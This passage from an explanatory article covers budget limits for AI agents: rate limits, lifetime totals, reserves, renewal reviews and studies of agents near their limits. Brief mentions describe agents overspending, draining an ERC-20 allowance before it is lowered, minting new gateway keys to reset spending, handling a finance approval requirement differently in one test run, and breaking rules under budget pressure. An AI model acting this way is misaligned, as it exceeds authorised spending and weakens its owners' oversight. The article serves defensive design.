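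The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independent projects, but it can't show how common they are. Khan chose popular projects on the software site GitHub that either offered a budget setting or had a public complaint about costs, then searched their reports for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Projects without such problems were therefore less likely to be included, and commercial products that keep their reports private are missing. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without regard to costs, 12 had possible cases, but only one person classified them.

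Two people classified the main catalogue independently. Khan measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was 0.837 for the type of report, such as a fixed bug or a feature request, but only 0.44 for the cause of the problem, so the numbers for each cause are rough. The 0.837 figure doesn't directly support the count of 63, because Khan used different categories from the raters' to separate incidents from other entries.

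To study the delegation problem, Khan had three sub-agents each make one model call at the same time from a shared budget with a balance of 60 thousandths of a cent. The faulty version checks the balance before each call and records the cost afterwards, so all three calls pass the check. Each call costs 23, and the total of 69 exceeds the balance. A lock prevents this by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money.

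| Version | Budget | Calls made | Spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Lock, in Rust (shorter prompt) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Split with affine types | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split with affine types | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The thirty repetitions add little, as Khan acknowledges, because the models ran at a setting that gives almost the same answer every time. The experiment shows how the error happens, but not how often it happens in practice. With a budget of 69 or more, even the faulty version would have been safe.

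The table also shows that reserving more than a call uses can block work that the total budget would cover. A budget of 60 is enough for two calls that use 23 each, but the locked versions allowed only one because they reserved 31 for each call. Splitting the budget gave each sub-agent 20, less than the reservation, so none of them did any work.

### Crashes and lost messages

Locks and careful division are not enough when the agents run on different machines. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how agents with a budget of two payments can make three. The coordinator allows agents A and B one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost. After a while the coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back its allowance and gives it to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment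 goes through.

A longer wait doesn't solve this, because if no reply arrives, the coordinator still can't tell whether the payment ever started. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until there is proof of what happened. The agent's system records the reservation before it sends anything. If no reply arrives, the system keeps the money in a separate category for uncertain payments. The money becomes available again only if the receiving service certifies that the payment didn't happen and that it will reject the old request if it arrives later. If nobody can establish whether the payment happened, the system writes the money off.

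Every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states: available, on its way to another agent, reserved, uncertain, spent or written off. The six amounts therefore add up to the original budget. Over a long run, the amount written off can only grow. If 1% of a purchasing agent's $10 orders stay uncertain forever, and none of that 1% went through, a $3,000 budget loses about $30 to payments that never happened. That loss is small enough to accept in return for a fixed total, but it could be much larger with an unreliable supplier.

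The paper also proves that no such system can let agents keep spending from a shared pot after they lose contact without risking an overspend. If $10 remains and two disconnected agents may both spend it, they can spend $20. To let disconnected agents work safely, the coordinator has to give each one an exclusive share beforehand, and it can't move money between them until they are back in contact. Money can also be counted twice when two agents pass work to the same specialist. If both pass on a reference to the same $100, the specialist has $100, not $200.

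Zhu and Wang tested the design by searching a limited set of possible event sequences and by crashing two processes at awkward moments. The budget held in every case they tried. They didn't test it with commercial language models or in a working business. The proofs assume that every payment passes through one gateway, that the gateway can enforce a maximum charge, and that the receiver gives reliable evidence of the outcome. Few office suppliers would provide a signed certificate that an order was never placed. An owner who deals with them can still follow the basic rule and count an uncertain order as spent until someone has checked.

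### Lifetime totals in current tools

Some tools available to owners today offer a total that doesn't renew. Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses that issue cards set an all-time spending limit on a card, as well as daily, monthly and other limits. The business can also set the limit for a cardholder, so that a replacement card doesn't bring a new allowance. The final charge can exceed the amount approved at purchase, for example when a restaurant adds a tip.

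Blockchains have a similar mechanism. Under ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens on Ethereum, an owner can approve an amount that another address may withdraw. Each withdrawal reduces the amount, and only the owner can raise it again. If an agent sees that the owner is about to lower an unused allowance from $3,000 to $1,000, it can withdraw $3,000 before the change and $1,000 after it, which is a known weakness of changing approvals. Many applications also ask for an unlimited allowance, which removes the protection. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offers spend permissions that act as rate limits, with an allowance that renews each period until an end date.

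LiteLLM, a model gateway, keeps a spending limit for each access key, and the limit never resets unless the operator sets a reset period. In Khan's tests, LiteLLM checked the cost only after each call, so the last call could push spending over the limit. Because LiteLLM counts spending separately for each key, an agent that can create keys can start again from zero.

Each of these tools counts only what the agent spends through it. An owner who wants to cap total spending at $3,000 can divide that budget among the payment channels, as they would among sub-agents, with perhaps $2,000 on the card, $700 in tokens and $300 for model calls.

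## Setting the numbers and deciding what happens when they run out

An owner can work out a full set of limits from a few facts about the job. For the office purchasing agent, suppose the following:

- The owner could bear to lose $3,000 over the agent's whole service and $400 through any one mistake.
- Someone checks the orders every other day and needs up to a day to act, so the response time R is three days.
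- Ordinary spending averages $60 a day and varies in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10.
- Suppliers deliver within five days of payment.

The total budget, B, comes from the first figure. The owner would lose all of it if everything the agent bought turned out to be worthless, so B is $3,000.

Based on ordinary work, the burst allowance b can be $100. Daily spending of $100 is four standard deviations above the average, so the agent should exceed it about once in 86 years.

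One mistake can cost at most b + rR, so the rate r can't exceed ($400 − $100)/3 = $100 a day. It also has to be above $60, or the agent can't keep up with its work. The owner chooses $100 to leave room for busy weeks. If the response time were seven days, the highest safe rate would be about $43 a day, which is less than the office needs. The owner would then have to check more often, accept a loss of at least $520 per mistake, or approve some purchases in person.

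The holding cap has to cover about $300 of goods in transit and $100 ready to spend. A $500 cap on everything the agent controls leaves about $100 of slack and limits how much the agent can grow its holdings by reinvesting earnings.

At $60 a day, $3,000 lasts 50 days, so the owner sets an expiry date 60 days after the start. On that day the agent's card and access stop working and any unspent money returns to the owner. Without an expiry date, an agent with nothing left to buy could keep its access for years.

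### The worst case under each limit

The table compares the rate limit of $100 a day (with b at $100), the total of $3,000, and both together, without the holding cap or the expiry date. It rests on these assumptions:

- The misuse starts when the agent has its full burst allowance and hasn't touched the total.
- The owner recovers nothing that the agent spends.
- The limiter checks every price before the purchase, and the agent can't get round it.
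- No purchase goes on costing money afterwards, as a lease would.
- Nobody renews the total.
- Each of the ten copies has its own full set of limits, and all ten misbehave at once.

| Case | Rate limit alone | Total alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stops the misuse after three days | $400 | $3,000 | $400 |
| Nobody ever notices (loss in the first year) | $36,600 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Ten copies, stopped after three days | $4,000 | $30,000 | $4,000 |
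| Ten copies, nobody ever notices (first year) | $366,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

If nobody notices the misuse, the 60-day expiry date would cap one agent's loss under the rate limit alone at $6,100, unless someone extends the date. If all ten copies draw on one ledger, the losses in the last two rows fall to the amounts in the first two rows.

### Running out with the work half done

Suppose the purchasing agent is switching the office to a new drinks supplier. It has cancelled the old contract but hasn't yet paid the new supplier's $90 deposit, and its budget is about to run out. The owner could have arranged for any of four things to happen when it does.

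| Response | What happens to the drinks | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | The office has none until someone steps in | Open contracts keep charging, and nobody may know what the agent left unfinished |
| Pause for approval | The office has none until the owner answers | The answer may come too late |
| Slower rate of $20 a day near the limit | The agent can pay the deposit after four and a half days | Other work falls behind, and fixed costs use up what is left |
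| Reserve for closing down | The agent reinstates the old contract | The reserve may be too small, or the agent may spend it on other things |

A hard stop is the firmest limit but a poor way to end ordinary work. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* sets one at $400 a month for each engineer and advises choosing a figure "you're willing to interrupt someone over". A blocked engineer has to wait until an administrator raises the limit or the next month begins. The administrator gets a warning at $300, about a week before the stop if spending is steady. But the example also allows 500 requests a minute. At that rate, and at two cents a request, a runaway agent would spend the remaining $100 in ten minutes.

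A warning therefore has to come early enough even if the agent spends as fast as the rate limit allows. If the purchasing agent's owner may take five days to answer, the agent could spend b + 5r = $600 in the meantime, so the warning should come when $600 is left for ordinary work.

A pause for approval fails if the approval takes longer than the work can wait. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a test in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 had no credits left and faced a service cut within six hours, while a budget extension would take 72 hours. Taking another team's credits required approval from the finance department. The agent reduced its own team's services to their documented safe minimums, which cut the projected shortfall from 900 credits to 500, then recorded that someone needed to act. The paper pairs this with a run in which the agent faced the same obstacle but made a different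 decision about the approval requirement, and it notes that such examples don't show how common either outcome is. The documented minimums let the agent cut back safely while it waited, so an owner should write down similar minimums in advance.

AWS recommends slowing an agent down as its daily budget runs low, so that heavy but normal use can continue, and reserving cutoffs for runaway sessions. Slowing the agent works less well when the budget doesn't renew. With $600 left, cutting the daily cap from $100 to $20 makes the money last at least 30 days, but the agent can do only a third of its ordinary work. If it also rents a server at $2 an hour, the rent alone would use up the $600 in 12.5 days.

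A reserve works best if the limiter takes the cost of closing down into account before each action. Let U be the amount the agent has already used, c the price of the next action, and K the cost of closing down safely from the position that the action leads to. The limiter allows the action only if

U + c + K ≤ B.

Every permitted action then leaves at least K unspent, so the agent always has enough left to close down. Suppose reinstating the old drinks contract costs $40. If the agent has only $30 left, the limiter refuses the cancellation, even though cancelling is free, because the agent couldn't pay to reinstate the contract.

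The owner may not know K for every action. A simpler method is to reserve a fixed amount that covers the most expensive closure, say $200 of the $3,000, and allow it to be spent only on listed closing steps, such as cancelling orders and returning goods. The reserve should be exempt from the daily cap, or the agent may have to wait until midnight to close down. However, if the agent can misuse the exemption, the worst loss in three days rises from $400 to $600.

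Closing down also takes model calls, so the agent needs a reserve of tokens as well as money. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) includes a token reserve for agents that search for answers. If the remaining share of tokens falls to a set threshold before the agent has an answer, the software halts the search and prompts the model to answer from the evidence it has. The run then still produces an answer, though it may be a poor one. A purchasing agent could use its last tokens to list open orders and unfinished tasks.

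The owner can combine these responses. The purchasing agent's owner gets a warning at $2,200, and ordinary work pauses at $2,800. If the owner doesn't answer within two days, the agent uses the reserve to close down. All work stops at $3,000.

### Renewal as a decision

When an agent has spent its $3,000 total, someone has to decide whether to give it more. If the owner approves every request as soon as it arrives, the total limits only how much the agent can spend between approvals. An agent that spends at its daily cap can then use $36,600 in a year, as much as it could under the rate limit alone.

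How much a renewal protects the owner depends on the chance that the reviewer notices something wrong. Suppose the agent wastes all its money and the reviewer has a chance q of noticing at each renewal, independently of earlier ones. The agent uses up 1/q budgets on average before the reviewer refuses, so the average loss is

B/q.

With B at $3,000, the average loss is $6,000 if q is 50% and $30,000 if q is 10%. Real reviews aren't independent, because someone who has missed a problem once will probably miss it again when shown the same screen. This makes the average loss higher than the formula gives for the same average q.

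The reviewer should therefore see more than the latest budget. If a supplier overcharges by $10 a day, as in the earlier example, each 50-day budget contains $500 of overcharging, which may look like ordinary variation in prices. By the sixth renewal the owner has lost $3,000, the most that was tolerable over the agent's whole service. A useful request for renewal would include:

- everything the agent has spent since the first grant, the number of grants and the time between them
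- everything it now controls, including undelivered goods, credit and borrowed money
- effects that will outlast the agent, such as contracts, published data, new permissions and child agents still at work
- changes to the agent since the last grant
- the cost of finishing the current work and the cost of closing it down now.

AWS recommends a cost review before an operator adds expensive tools, upgrades the model or gives the agent more autonomy. A renewal is a good time to check that nobody has skipped one of these reviews.

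The two costs in the last item matter because unfinished work makes every extension look worthwhile. An owner who has spent $2,800 on a project will readily pay another $150 to finish it, and may do so ten times. If the estimated cost of finishing doesn't fall from one renewal to the next, the reviewer should consider closing the project. The agent can estimate this cost, but it may be wrong. *BAGEN* (2026) tests how well agents make such estimates by asking them to give a range for the budget they still need or to answer "impossible". It records both the tokens saved by stopping hopeless runs and the rate of false aborts, because an agent that gives up too readily also wastes work.

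Reviews also take time. One purchasing agent with a 50-day budget needs about seven reviews a year, but a person overseeing a hundred such agents would face about three every working day and would soon start approving them by habit. Larger budgets would mean fewer and more careful reviews, but would allow a larger loss before each one. The owner could also set a second ceiling, such as $12,000 in total spending since the first grant, that only a different person can raise.

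### How people and agents respond to limits

People who will lose their unspent money have a reason to spend it on things they hardly need. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) tested this in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, using data on purchases by the US federal government, where many budgets expire at the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the average for the other weeks, which amounts to almost 9% of the year's total. Information technology projects from the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings. The agencies chose what to buy and when, so some of the gap in ratings could reflect different kinds of project, but the pattern is what one would expect if officials rush to use up their money.

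Liebman and Mahoney also analyse the gains from letting agencies carry unused money into the next year. For an agent, a capped carry-over would reduce the pressure to spend without allowing a large burst later. A daily cap also limits any rush to spend before the budget expires. The purchasing agent can spend at most $800 in the last week, about 1.9 times its usual $420.

The human result may not carry over to AI agents. A government official may fear a smaller budget next year or want to finish a favourite project. A language-model agent has no such reason unless its goal, its training or its notes from earlier sessions supply one. An agent could acquire such a reason if its owner bases each new budget on how much of the last budget the agent used.

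In tests, agents have often left most of their allowance unused. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave a search agent a set number of searches and page visits to answer difficult questions from the web. Raising the cap on each from 30 to 100 increased the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent stopped because it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck, without knowing how much it had left. The researchers then added a tracker that showed the agent its used and remaining calls after every step. Success rates rose under the same caps:

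| Task | Cap on tool calls | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 100 of each kind | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Software repairs (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |

Showing the agent how many calls it had left didn't make it use them all. In the customer service test with a cap of 50 calls, it used 6.8 on average with the tracker and 6.6 without. But each task had its own allowance, so the agent had no need to save calls for later tasks. The models tested are also fairly old now.

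An owner's instructions can still cause a rush of spending. Liu and colleagues also built a version that kept starting new attempts until an allowance ran out. It used 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, compared with 10 cents for the ordinary agent. At least some of the extra spending was useful, because this version answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, or 18.7% if it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check.

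An agent that knows its budget may still exceed it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated apps and a simple grid world. The models saw their total and remaining budget at every turn, and nothing stopped them from exceeding it. Before further training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs on the app tasks at most of the budgets tested. Training that penalised going over budget improved both compliance and success within the budget, including at some budgets the models hadn't seen in training.

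The type of penalty for going over budget affected how the models behaved near the limit. One method gave over-budget runs no reward. Another gave them a negative score, so failing within budget scored higher than succeeding over it. The negative score generally produced the best compliance, but its rate of success within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 points for the no-reward method. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty may make a model hesitate near the limit.

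No method produced perfect compliance, and the paper concludes that "a strict deployment budget therefore still requires a cutoff". But if a cutoff also ends every training run at the limit, the agent's perfect compliance in training is no evidence that it would stop on its own. The experiments covered two sizes of one model family, mostly with one training run per method. Each budget lasted for a single task, so the results don't show how an agent would behave if it expected a renewal.

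A limit on the number of actions can also lead an agent to do more in each one. Lamb and colleagues' trained models made about 1.9 calls to the apps per step when they had ten steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. The prompt encouraged this batching, which did no harm in that setting. But a purchasing agent limited to three orders a day may place three large ones. The limit should apply to whatever causes the harm, which in this case is the amount of money spent.

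When several tasks share a budget, an agent may do worse on the later ones. In *R^3-Bench* (2026), models worked through six problems on one shared budget, and in tests without tools, every model was less accurate in the last position than in the first. When the budget was tight, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used the budget on others. When it was looser, they more often stopped too early on a problem despite having enough left to continue. A separate budget for each important task would protect the later ones.

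Expiry dates may affect agents less predictably. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that negotiating agents coped well with a turn limit but badly with a time limit stated once at the start. Reminding them at every turn to act with urgency changed their behaviour more than a numerical countdown did. An owner should therefore have software outside the agent start the closing steps, rather than rely on the agent to remember the expiry date and finish in time.

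An agent close to a limit may also be more likely to break other rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that pressure builds up during a run as permitted actions become slower, more expensive or impossible. It also argues that this pressure depends partly on the resources left, so two agents with the same model can face very different pressure. If this is right, tests with a full budget will miss some of the worst behaviour, and an owner should also test the agent with its budget almost used up.

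### Signs of a badly set limit

Each of these signs can come from a bad limit or a misbehaving agent, so the owner has to find out which before changing the numbers.

| Sign | Problem with the limit | Problem with the agent | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant renewals | The total is too small for the job | Waste, or a job that never gets nearer to its end | Whether finished work rises with spending |
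| Spending just under the cap | The rate is too low for ordinary work | It fills whatever allowance it gets, or avoids an alarm | Whether the office has unmet needs |
| A rush before expiry | The total is too large for the period, or the next grant depends on using up this one | Its instructions tell it to use everything | Whether late purchases are as useful as earlier ones |
| Tasks abandoned midway | There is no closing reserve, or early tasks use up the money | It gives up too soon or misjudges costs | How much money was left when each task stopped |

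The owner can use the purchasing agent's ordinary spending to decide when to investigate. The agent would normally spend $95 or more on only about one day in 4,300, so two such days in a month need an explanation. The $2,800 for ordinary work should last about 47 days, with less than a 1% chance of running out by day 44, so a renewal request that arrives even a few days early is worth investigating.

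If the agent regularly spends close to $100 a day, the owner can lower the cap to $80 for two weeks. If the office runs short of supplies, the spending was necessary. If spending falls and nobody misses anything, the agent was spending more than it needed to because the cap allowed it, and the owner can keep the lower cap, which would also reduce the worst loss in three days from $400 to $340.
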